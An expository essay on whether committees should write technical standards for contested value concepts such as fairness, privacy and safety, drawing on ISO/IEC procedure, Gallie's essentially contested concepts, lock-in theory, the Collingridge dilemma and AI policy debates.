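# When Is a Contested Value Concept Ready to Be Written into Technical Standards?

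## What technical standards do, and what makes a value concept contested

A technical standard is a document that sets out terms, procedures, tests or requirements for repeated use. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, the strength of ladders and the format of web pages. Over the past three decades, committees have also written standards for things that people value and argue about, including privacy, computer security, the accessibility of websites to disabled people and, more recently, the fairness and safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers can settle a disagreement about the width of a container by measuring it, but people who agree on every fact about a product may still disagree about whether it respects privacy, because they mean different things by privacy. The people who write, study and rely on standards disagree about whether a committee should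 go ahead with a standard when the meaning of a concept is disputed, or wait.

The two largest general-purpose standards organisations, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results (*ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies*, 2019). According to a note to the definition, standards "should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This suits ladders better than privacy, because engineers have many settled results about when a ladder breaks, while nobody has a comparable set of results about what privacy is.

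ISO's *Consumers and Standards* lists several kinds of organisation that write standards: national, regional and international bodies, consortia of businesses, single firms writing for their own use, and government departments that need standards to support regulations. ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee, JTC 1, in 1987 to handle information technology. It had produced more than 3,000 documents by 2020, according to *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020). Experts draft the documents, but they take part through their national standards bodies, which do the voting.

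### How a standard binds anyone

Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A manufacturer can ignore a "should", but not a "shall", and still claim to conform. Documents about values from outside the standards bodies tend to use looser wording. Lewis and colleagues sorted the statements in three prominent sets of AI principles into requirements, recommendations and permissions. The principles came from a European Commission expert group, the engineers' association IEEE and the OECD. The researchers had to decide how to classify words like "critical", "important" and "advisable", and they added an "unspecified" class for statements that seemed to demand something without any of the usual verbs. It is hard to see how anyone could audit a company against such a statement.

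Auditing matters because conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product or an organisation meets a standard, depends on requirements that can be checked. The maker may do the assessment itself and sign a declaration, a customer may do it, or an independent body may test the product and issue a certificate.

Using a standard is voluntary, as ISO/IEC note, unless a law or a contract cites it. European Union law gives some standards a status between voluntary and compulsory. The European Commission can ask the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law, called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is known as the presumption of conformity. A firm can prove compliance another way, but then it has to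 make the whole case itself.

For example, EU legislators require that toys not endanger children, and a committee wrote the toy standard EN 71, which sets specific tests for this. In one test, a toy for children under three fails if it, or a part that comes off it, fits entirely inside a small cylinder. The EU's AI Act relies on the same mechanism for high-risk AI systems.

### Four kinds of document

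"A standard for fairness" or "a standard for safety" could mean at least four kinds of standard, which require very different amounts of agreement. Cycle helmets are a convenient example because they are uncontroversial.

- A **vocabulary** defines terms, such as "helmet", "headform" or "retention system". ISO and the IEC published one for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022.
- A **process standard** sets out what an organisation must do and document. A helmet maker might have to keep records of each batch, investigate complaints and train its inspectors. The Croatian standards institute, in HZN's *Types of standards*, describes such a standard as one with requirements that a process must fulfil "to establish its fitness for purpose". A maker can meet every one of them and still sell a poor helmet.
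- A **test method** describes how to measure something: strap the helmet to a metal headform, drop it on an anvil at a given speed, record the peak acceleration. It contains no pass mark.
- A **property standard** adds the pass mark. Under the European helmet standard EN 1078, the headform may not exceed 250 g (250 times the acceleration of gravity) when it strikes a flat anvil at 5.42 metres per second.

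Published documents often mix these. HZN use the term "product standard" for roughly what appears here as a property standard, and observe that it may also contain terminology, sampling rules and tests. But the distinction matters when a committee is stuck. Members who cannot agree on a pass mark may still agree on how to run the test, and members who cannot agree on a test may still agree that firms should write down which test they used. (ISO and the IEC also publish documents of lower standing than a full standard, such as Technical Specifications, for subjects still under development.)

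### Consensus in a standards body

A standard is by definition a product of consensus, but "consensus" has a technical sense here that does not prevent a committee from writing a standard for a disputed concept.

ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus in the *Directives, Part 1*, their joint rulebook, for which ISO (2026) announced a starting date of 5 October 2026. Consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. The committee's chair judges whether consensus exists. The committee's leaders also determine, case by case, which interests count as concerned and whether an important part of them is opposed. If so, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the opposition. They need not succeed,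 because sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto", but those who lose may appeal.

National bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments are not counted.

Two of these rules have an odd effect when the subject is a value. The first is that ISO/IEC encourage a national body to abstain when it has no consensus at home, as when a country's experts are split over what a concept means. Suppose a committee has thirty participating members, and only they vote. If twelve abstain because their own experts are divided, fourteen vote in favour and four vote against, the draft passes with 78% of the votes counted but the support of fewer than half the members. The second is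 that a national body that votes no because it thinks the draft gets fairness wrong must put this as a technical comment. If the committee's leaders doubt that the comment is technical, and the two sides cannot settle the matter, it goes to the organisation's management board.

Such rules are useful because without them a single determined objector could block anything. But they test whether the parties will accept a text, and parties can accept a text while understanding the concept behind it differently. A delegate who takes privacy to be secrecy and a delegate who takes it to be control over one's own information can both vote for a clause on encryption. Delegates who agree on what privacy is may also disagree about who pays for it.

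Lewis and colleagues argue that attempts at standards that need consensus on values are likely to be "curtailed by the variation in value systems encountered across the globe". This is plausible if consensus means a shared moral outlook. But consensus in the procedural sense may still be possible, because the procedure does not require a shared outlook.

### Essentially contested concepts

The standard philosophical account of this sort of disagreement is *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956). In Gallie's example, two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera presumably agree on what oil paint is, and one of them is simply wrong. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they probably disagree about what a work of art is. Gallie held that the proper use of some concepts "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper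 uses". Argument cannot settle these disputes, though every side can support its position with respectable arguments and evidence.

To show how this could be so, Gallie imagined a sport something like skittles, in which each team has its own style. One bowls for speed, another for direction, another for swerve or spin. There are no points or official judges. "The champions" are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that their team does. The teams are all playing the same game, because they learned it by imitating the same admired model and still accept that model's authority, but they disagree about which features of its play mattered most.

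Gallie drew a set of conditions from the sport, which democracy, one of the paper's real examples, helps to illustrate. The concept is *appraisive*, because to call a government democratic is normally to praise it. The thing being praised is *internally complex*, and people can reasonably describe it by *ranking its parts differently*. Some see democracy as above all the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, while others put first the equal chance of every citizen to hold office, or the continuous participation of citizens in political life. The concept is also *open*, because nobody can specify in advance how it will apply as circumstances change. Finally, each party knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some appreciation of their criteria, so it uses the concept, in Gallie's phrase, "both aggressively and defensively".

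People in a dispute with all these features might still be using one word for several different things. Gallie added two conditions to exclude such cases. First, the rival users must all trace the concept back to an *exemplar* whose authority they accept, as many political movements trace theirs to the French Revolution. Second, it must be plausible that *competition* among the rival uses keeps the exemplar's achievement alive or improves it.

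Gallie remarked that a quantitative scoring system would be difficult, if not impossible, to operate in the imaginary sport, since nobody could say whether a fine display of speed beats a fine display of direction. A property standard is a scoring system, and those who assess conformity act as its judges. Writing one for an essentially contested concept means favoring one reading of it, much like awarding points for speed in Gallie's sport. His condition about competition gives a reason to hesitate. If rivalry between readings improves them, a standard that ends the rivalry also ends that source of improvement, and no test will detect the loss.

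Gallie, however, made the defence of continued rivalry subject to "very stringent conditions". Rivalry might frustrate the activity that the concept is meant to encourage, or do too much harm in other ways. For example, a web developer who faces five incompatible accounts of accessibility may reasonably do nothing.

Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to professionalism in medicine. Rival camps both claim the physician William Osler as an ancestor, and neither has its facts wrong. They differ in how they weigh autonomy against accountability, and self-regulation against public oversight. Bowker writes that ranking such goods is "a moral judgement, not an empirical finding". If that is right, a committee cannot settle the ranking through more research.

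The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has complained that lawyers use "essentially contested" to mean little more than "very hotly contested", whereas Gallie used "essentially" to mean that the disagreement is about the core of a concept and not merely its edges. Gallie also didn't offer a way to tell, in the middle of a dispute, whether it is endless or just unfinished, and a standards committee usually cannot know. The weaker term "contested value concept" is therefore more useful. It means an evaluative idea whose proper meaning informed people dispute while agreeing that it matters.

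Later philosophers, among them H. L. A. Hart, John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, made the structure clearer by separating a concept from the conceptions of it. People who argue about fairness share the concept of fairness but hold different conceptions, or readings, of it. Dworkin imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he is ready to learn from his children that one of them was mistaken, because he meant them to follow the concept and not his list. If he had told them to decide every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have given them a conception.

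A clause that reads "the provider shall treat applicants fairly" is like the father's first instruction: it states a concept and leaves each assessor to supply a conception, so their verdicts will differ. A clause with a test and a threshold lays down a conception, even if the committee doesn't realize it. International agreements on values usually state only the concept, which helps to explain why they are easier to reach. Lewis and colleagues recall that Asian governments preparing for the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights accepted that human rights are universal but also insisted that they be interpreted in light of national and regional histories, cultures and religions.

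### Four disputes that are easy to run together

When someone says that a concept is "too contested to standardise", they may mean that people disagree about any of four things: what the word means, how to measure the thing, how much of it is enough, or who gets to decide. Safety is a good example for showing how these disagreements differ, because standards bodies have been defining it for decades.

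ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, instructs committees on how to write about safety in any standard. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Every ISO and IEC committee can therefore use the same definition, although it reflects a choice about what counts as harm. A person who loses a job offer to a biased hiring test, for example, has not been harmed in this sense unless their health also suffers. The definition has been fairly stable. The earlier edition from ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

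ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk, which determines how much safety is enough, as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". It gives no number for this level. Drafters may also weigh the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, along with suitability for purpose and cost. They need to review the level as technology and knowledge improve. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical energy storage systems in the IEC's online dictionary, has a similar definition and a note that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

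The drafters of the European and American helmet standards understood safety in much the same way, and both measured peak acceleration, but they still chose different limits and impact speeds. The European standard allows 250 g in an impact at 5.42 metres per second. The American federal rule allows 300 g in a faster impact, at 6.2 metres per second.

Guide 51 leaves measurement mostly to the committees for particular products, which should include test methods and other guidance for checking that protective measures work. ISO/IEC describe "the critical issue for drafters" as whether the committee will assess the risks itself, for specific and known hazards, or leave this to the reader of the standard, typically a manufacturer, for hazards that the manufacturer identifies. Leaving it to the reader can move a judgement about tolerable risk from the committee to the manufacturer's own staff.

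Drafters are also advised to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add nothing, because the public may think they mean there is no risk. They should instead use terms that name the objective, such as "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" and "slip resistant" rather than "safe" flooring. This replaces a broad evaluative word with a narrower description that can be tested.

### Measuring a disputed concept

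Operationalisation is the step from a concept to something that people can observe, count or test. In the helmet case, the step is from safety to the peak acceleration of a metal headform. Measurement researchers strictly separate two questions about any such step.

Reliability is the degree to which independent assessors, or repeated tests, reach the same result on the same case. If two laboratories drop identical helmets and record nearly identical figures, the test is reliable. Validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Laboratories can agree closely on the results of a drop test that records only straight-line acceleration, but the test still misses the sudden twisting of the head that contributes to concussion.

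Validity is harder to assess when a concept is contested, because it depends on the conception, and someone must choose one first. Suppose outsiders cannot read a database, but the people whose records it holds cannot see or delete them. An audit of the database's encryption may be a valid test of privacy as secrecy, but it is nearly useless as a test of privacy as control over information.

A committee can test reliability without making such a choice, by giving the same product to ten assessors and counting how often they agree. This makes reliability the easier property to achieve, but close agreement among assessors can be mistaken for evidence that the concept has been settled.

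### A worked example: two definitions of fairness

Suppose an employer gives an entrance test to two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified for the job, and in group B, 20 are. In both groups, the test passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 | 16 |
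| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 | 16 |
| All who pass | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The test is fair on one reasonable definition, because equally qualified people have equal chances of passing whatever their group. It fails another definition, which requires a pass to mean the same thing for everyone, because a member of group A who passes has an 80% chance of being qualified and a member of group B who passes has only a 50% chance. An employer who notices this will start to discount passes from group B, including the 16 that were deserved.

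The employer could try to fix this by making the test stricter for unqualified applicants from group B, so that only 5% of them pass. Four unqualified people then pass alongside the 16 qualified ones, and the qualified share of those who pass rises to 80%, as in group A. But an unqualified applicant from group A is then four times as likely to pass as one from group B, so the test no longer meets the first definition.

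The trouble is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *T* the rate at which the test passes the qualified and *F* the rate at which it passes the unqualified. The share of passes that go to qualified people is then

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If *T* and *F* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the test passes only qualified applicants or only unqualified ones.

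General versions of this result are well known. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that three attractive fairness conditions on risk scores can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rates. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when those rates differ, an imperfect test whose positive results are equally likely to be correct in both groups will generally have unequal error rates. She studied a score that American courts used to predict reoffending.

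The parties in the example disagree about what fairness requires, and better data will not settle that. Everyone can agree on who is qualified, who passed and how to count them. (In real hiring, measurement would often be a problem too, since records of who counts as "qualified" may carry old biases.) A more generous threshold would not help much, because the gap between 80% and 50% is large on any scale. If one certifier compares pass rates among equally qualified applicants and another compares how many passes were deserved, the employer can submit the same test to both and receive one certificate and one refusal, although neither certifier has made a mistake.

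## The case for waiting until the concept is settled

People who want committees to wait until a value concept is settled may still support standards for values, but they think a standard does lasting damage if it is written while informed people still dispute the concept. They argue that a committee must choose one conception of the value to write a testable requirement, and that this choice becomes hard to undo once firms adopt the standard. They also argue that buyers and the public take the certificate as proof of the value, which may be absent, and that the parties with the most to gain from a particular conception have the most reason to start drafting first.

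The claim that the committee must choose one definition is the easiest to defend. In the hiring example, the employer's test could not meet both definitions of fairness, so a pass mark for "fairness" has to favour one. The US Department of Defense made a similar choice in its 1983 computer security criteria, the "Orange Book", which graded systems mainly on how well they kept secrets. If a committee writes a vague clause instead, each assessor makes the choice privately. The claim is much weaker for a process standard, because a firm can document which definition it used without the committee endorsing any.

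### Lock-in

The idea that adoption makes a choice hard to undo comes from economics. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, which is called increasing returns. For example, a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it (see the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*). Arthur showed that early chance events can decide which technology wins, that the winner is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

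Suppose 100 firms can certify their products under either an old standard or a new one. On its own merits, the old standard is worth 20 points to a firm and the new one is worth 50. Each standard is worth one more point to a firm for every other firm that uses it, because more auditors know it and more customers recognise the certificate. All 100 firms currently use the old standard.

| | Worth to each firm that does this |
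|---|---|
| All 100 stay with the old standard | 20 + 99 = 119 |
| One firm moves alone | 50 + 0 = 50 |
| All 100 move together | 50 + 99 = 149 |

Every firm would gain 30 points if they all moved, but a firm that moves alone loses 69. A firm gains by switching only once 35 others have switched, so no firm wants to be among the first 35. Arthur found that rational expectations can make this worse. In this example, a firm that expects the others to stay will stay too, even if it knows that all of them would prefer to leave.

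A short head start is enough to put the old standard in this position. Once it has 31 more users than the better one, every newcomer does better by joining it, and the lead grows. If retraining staff and repeating the audits lowers each firm's payoff by 40 points, the firms don't benefit from switching even if they all move together.

In one respect, the example makes switching look easier than it would be for a value standard, because the firms themselves receive the 30 points. If the standard is about fairness in hiring, most of the benefit of a better conception goes to job applicants, who have no say in the switch. In the EU, the presumption of conformity can also discourage firms from leaving a harmonised standard, since they would lose it by doing so. On the other hand, two employers can use different fairness tests without the compatibility problems that two railways with different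 gauges have. How strongly a value standard locks in therefore depends on how much law, training and purchasing has come to rely on it.

### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were already finding ways to prevent jamming, and some sold machines with a layout David considered more sensible.

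Touch typing came next, and its inventors adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Typists had reason to learn the layout that most employers owned, and as more of them learned it, employers had more reason to buy it. Manufacturers of other layouts switched to QWERTY because they could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain. By the mid-1890s the industry was locked in. In David's judgement, competition had driven it "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the Dvorak layout, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. In those experiments, retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

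Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, went through the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the history of competition between keyboards. They found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. The Navy study is a weak support for David's story. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak himself apparently oversaw the research in some capacity, and critics say that people who retrain on any layout get faster. (Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving things out too, concerning the man who ran a government study in 1956.)

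Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for market participants who would stay with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

I would not rest a case for delay on QWERTY, then, and David himself called his story "simply illustrative".

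Arthur's model still holds, because it shows only that lock-in can happen. The experiments are also less reassuring about values than about keyboards. A typist can time herself, but a rejected applicant cannot see a hiring test's error rates, so there is less pressure to replace a bad fairness standard than a bad keyboard. Everyone in the QWERTY dispute agreed that typing speed mattered, yet they argued for decades over which layout was better. With fairness, people also disagree about what "better" means. Advocates of waiting can reasonably say that a committee's choice will be hard to reverse, but not that committees usually get stuck with the worse option.

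QWERTY poses another problem for those who favor waiting, since it became standard without a committee choosing it. Firms can likewise converge on one conception of a value while a committee waits.

### False assurance

A certificate can mislead even if the standard behind it is easy to change. Life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal, is an example. ISO has standards for it, but an analyst can comply with them using measured, calculated or estimated data. In *Controversy and consensus*, Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues (2025) write that the label "ISO-compliant" nevertheless conveys "a veneer of rigor and comparability". The problem is worst for technologies still in the laboratory, where data are scarce and the results depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

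The researchers held workshops on whether such technologies need their own standards. Opponents argued that compliance can hide subjective modelling, that many decision-makers don't fully understand what the label entails, and that standards can "entrench context-dependent value choices as requirements". Supporters replied that analysts without a standard fall back on informal habits, which can be worse. For example, analysts of new battery chemistries often borrow the lifetimes of lithium-ion batteries, which probably biases their results. The researchers also polled conference participants, who split almost evenly on this and five other disputed propositions. This is testimony from practitioners and doesn't show how often a label has misled anyone.

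Suppose a certifier approves the employer's original test in the hiring example as "fair" because equally qualified applicants have equal chances of passing. A manager who sees the certificate may assume that a pass means the same thing for everyone, although a pass from group B is much less likely to be deserved. Without the certificate, the manager might have asked whether passes were equally reliable for both groups.

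False assurance is a reason for delay if the certificate replaces checks that somebody would otherwise have made. If nobody was checking, even a narrow certificate may be an improvement. An easier remedy than delay is to call the certificate "equal pass rates among qualified applicants" and leave out the word "fair", much as ISO and the IEC recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

### Who drafts first

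Drafting takes years of meetings, and the benefits of a favourable definition go mostly to a few firms. A company that sells encryption gains if "privacy" comes to mean secrecy. The people whose records it holds might prefer a definition that lets them see and delete those records, but each of them has little reason to join a committee. While the concept is unsettled, outsiders also lack an agreed definition for showing that a draft is slanted.

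Early drafters can have a lot of power even if they have nothing to sell. David Clark was the Internet's chief protocol architect from 1981 to 1989, and the Internet's technical documents appeared in a series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. In a 1988 interview (Pelkey, 2010, *Interview of Dave Clark*), he said that his group kept "editorial control over the RFCs, which is how we control the community", and that it exercised this control "in a very open way". He also said that the group had deliberately changed the names of its committees so that people could not find them, because meetings grew too large to be workable.

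Control by a small group is not always harmful, since the Internet turned out well enough under it. But that group was mostly deciding how to move data between machines, and its members could see whether the data arrived. A small group that defines fairness has no comparable way to find out that it was wrong. Waiting helps with this only if the absent parties use the time to organise, because otherwise the same firms will draft the standard five years later with more money.

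### Clark's account of timing

Clark is also credited with a theory of when standards should be written. Campus Degrees' *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014) reproduces the version in Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks*. In this account, activity around a new subject has two peaks, or "elephants". The first is a burst of research papers and meetings, and the second comes later, when companies discover the subject and invest billions. Committees should write standards in the trough between them. If they write earlier, they may not understand the subject well enough, and the standards will be bad. If they write later, companies will have already invested in different approaches and will ignore the standards. If the trough is too short, the drafters may get crushed between the elephants.

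It isn't clear how much of this is Clark's. He lists "The Apocalypse of Two Elephants" on his MIT web page, *David Clark*, with the comment "I never said that", but doesn't say whether he also rejects the idea. His slides for a 1992 talk, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, include elephants, but the distant ones he wanted the audience to fear were problems such as poor network security. He did tell Pelkey that something not "trapped inside of a standards process can evolve fairly quickly". He was talking about CHAOS, a set of network protocols that became very popular at MIT but nowhere else.

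The textbook's example is OSI, a family of network protocols that many experts in 1989 expected to dominate. By the time the protocols appeared, research universities were already using the rival TCP/IP protocols, and vendors did not want to support two systems. Each company waited for another to go first, and none did. OSI came too late, so its failure supports only half of the theory and is no evidence about standards that come too early. The textbook also lists OSI's technology, implementations and politics as causes of the failure. Clark told Pelkey that TCP/IP also had help from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which paid people to make it available on a range of operating systems.

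Still, the theory is useful for thinking about a field in which the two peaks coincide. A committee that needs three years to write a standard has enough time if research calms down in year five and heavy investment starts in year ten. If investment starts in year six, companies will invest before the standard is ready. If it starts in year three, while researchers are still arguing about the basics, any standard will be written before the research settles and still come too late for the market.

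AI looks like this last case. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI systems while researchers disagree about what it would mean for those systems to be aligned with human intentions and how to test for it. Waiting for the research to settle does not bring back the trough, because company practices become harder to change in the meantime. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. The timing theory therefore supports waiting much less in AI than it first appears to, and gives more support to writing standards only for the parts where research has settled.

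The US standards agency NIST took roughly that position in its 2024 plan for AI standards, which separated topics that were ready for standardization from topics that needed more scientific groundwork. David Clark has also urged caution about AI, saying that "maybe we need to slow things down and think a bit" (quoted in Woods, 2026, *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark*), but he was talking about the technology rather than its standards. Neither NIST nor Clark proposed that committees stop work until everyone agrees on the values involved.

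### Waiting for agreement that may never come

A good reason not to propose waiting for consensus is that, if Gallie was right, disputes about some concepts never end, so standards for them would never be written. Employers would keep using hiring tests, each with some conception of fairness built in, and no standard would apply to them. An advocate of waiting could accept this for an essentially contested concept, but a committee usually cannot know that it is dealing with one.

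A weaker version of the view avoids this problem by requiring the committee to wait only for agreement on clear cases and on a measure, not on the concept itself.

A case is clear when the rival conceptions lead to the same verdict. Suppose, for the same two groups of applicants, that a different test treats group A as before but passes 40% of both the qualified and the unqualified people in group B. Only 8 of the 20 qualified people in group B pass, along with 32 unqualified ones. The test is unfair on the first definition because qualified applicants have an 80% chance of passing in group A but only a 40% chance in group B. It is also unfair on the second, because 80% of those who pass in group A are qualified, compared with 20% in group B. People who disagree about how to define fairness can still agree to reject this test. They can also agree to approve one that passes 80% of the qualified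 applicants in each group and none of the unqualified.

People agree on a measure when they all accept the same way of counting. Both camps need to know how many qualified and unqualified people passed in each group, even though they then compare different numbers. Similarly, participants in the workshops on life cycle assessment still disagreed about how and what to standardise, but they agreed that standardised reporting would make studies more transparent.

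A committee with both kinds of agreement could write a test method, and perhaps a pass mark that excludes only the clear failures. It would have to leave the employer's original test undecided and say so on the certificate. It would also have to watch for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim at it. Some concepts will not get this far, because the rival camps cannot name one product they would all reject, or because assessors get different counts for the same product. In those cases a committee should still wait, and researchers can meanwhile collect examples and improve the counting.

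## The case for writing standards early

People who want to write standards early accept much of the case for waiting, including that a first standard for fairness or safety will probably contain mistakes. But they think that delay also does harm, that the harm grows over time, and that a committee can often find wording that opposing groups will accept while still disagreeing about the underlying value.

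### The Collingridge dilemma

Advocates of early standards usually start from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Collingridge argued that people could control a technology while it is young, but at that stage they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

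Suppose a company sells a hiring test to three employers. The company could change the scoring in an afternoon, but it has too few results to tell whether the test treats any group badly. Eight years later, 2,000 employers use the test, and researchers have shown that it treats at least one group badly. By then the employers have trained their staff on the scores, written them into contracts and defended them in court. A new scoring method would call into question the decisions they made using the old scores.

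Advocates of early standards rely on the second half of the dilemma, that control declines as a committee waits. Giving up some control to gain knowledge may be a fair trade if the missing knowledge is about facts. It is a worse trade if the dispute is about values, because eight years of results will not settle what fairness requires. The early drafters' best argument is that if the concept is essentially contested, a committee that waits for agreement gives up control and never gets the agreement.

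Recent writers on AI make similar arguments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on case studies, including telecommunications and the EU's INSPIRE directive on geographic data, to argue that reconciling incompatible systems costs far more once they are established. But agencies can make their maps compatible without agreeing on a contested concept such as fairness. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) applies the dilemma to AI consciousness, a highly unsettled concept, and warns against waiting for proof before building "governance capacity". A country can build that capacity without a test for consciousness, so the warning is only weak support for an early standard.

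Late control also works more often than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls often catch up. Regulators cleaned up cars even though millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Estimated annual deaths from respiratory illness due to American coal power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Most of the successes, however, involved pollutants and physical processes that scientists already understood. Regulators have had more trouble with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology. Hiring tests and general-purpose AI systems look more like these harder cases than like coal plants.

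The first half of the dilemma also applies to early drafters, who know as little about a young technology as everyone else. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, notes that some early efforts to regulate cyberspace went too far. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions whose mistakes could be found quickly and corrected easily. An early standard may fail this test, because lock-in can make it hard to change. Anyone who cites Collingridge in favour of early drafting should therefore also explain how the committee will correct its mistakes.

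### Agreement without shared reasons

Advocates of writing standards early argue that a committee can write a testable requirement while its members still dispute the concept. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two people may agree that a rejected applicant should be able to see her test score, even though one thinks that privacy means control over one's own information and the other just wants applicants to catch clerical errors.

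*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulas, such as equality under the law. Abstract formulas help people write a constitution together despite their disagreements. They are much less useful in a standard, because each assessor has to decide what the formula means.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy, which they defined broadly enough to include standards. They described two loose groups of researchers, one worried mainly about near-term problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other about what far more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas proposed that the groups cooperate on selected policies, including measures against AI-made disinformation, without settling whose worry mattered more.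 They thought this kind of agreement made sense when a disagreement looked intractable and a practical problem was urgent. They also thought it would become more difficult to reach as public perceptions and the interests of those involved hardened.

The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. Biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and arguably lost a chance to influence policy. Three cases chosen with their outcomes known cannot show that unity, or the lack of it, caused those outcomes.

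The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published two years later, offers a better test because critics from the near-term camp responded to it in detail. The letter called for, among many other things, "provenance and watermarking systems to help distinguish real from synthetic". Provenance systems record where a file came from, and a watermark is a signal embedded in the file. The signatories feared that machines would flood information channels with propaganda, and they also wanted to track leaked models.

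Four researchers whose work the letter cited, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, accused it of "fearmongering and AI hype". But they agreed with its request for watermarking, which they said they had proposed in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They had different reasons for wanting it, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their complaint that synthetic media "reproduces systems of oppression and endangers our information ecosystem".

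A committee could turn this request into a clause such as "the provider shall mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format". People who fear runaway AI and people who fear the companies that sell it could both vote for this clause, and an assessor wouldn't need to know their reasons to check compliance.

The letter's main demand was a pause of at least six months in training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. Mitchell objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A committee could have removed the vagueness by naming an amount of computing power, but this would not have given the critics a reason of their own to accept the clause, because they disputed what should be measured. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic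 Parrots* traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". If that is right, a small system used by a careless employer may do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory, and a limit on power is aimed at the wrong thing.

A committee could check for this by having each camp write down its own reason for supporting a clause. If one camp can only repeat the other's reason, the two camps probably don't actually agree.

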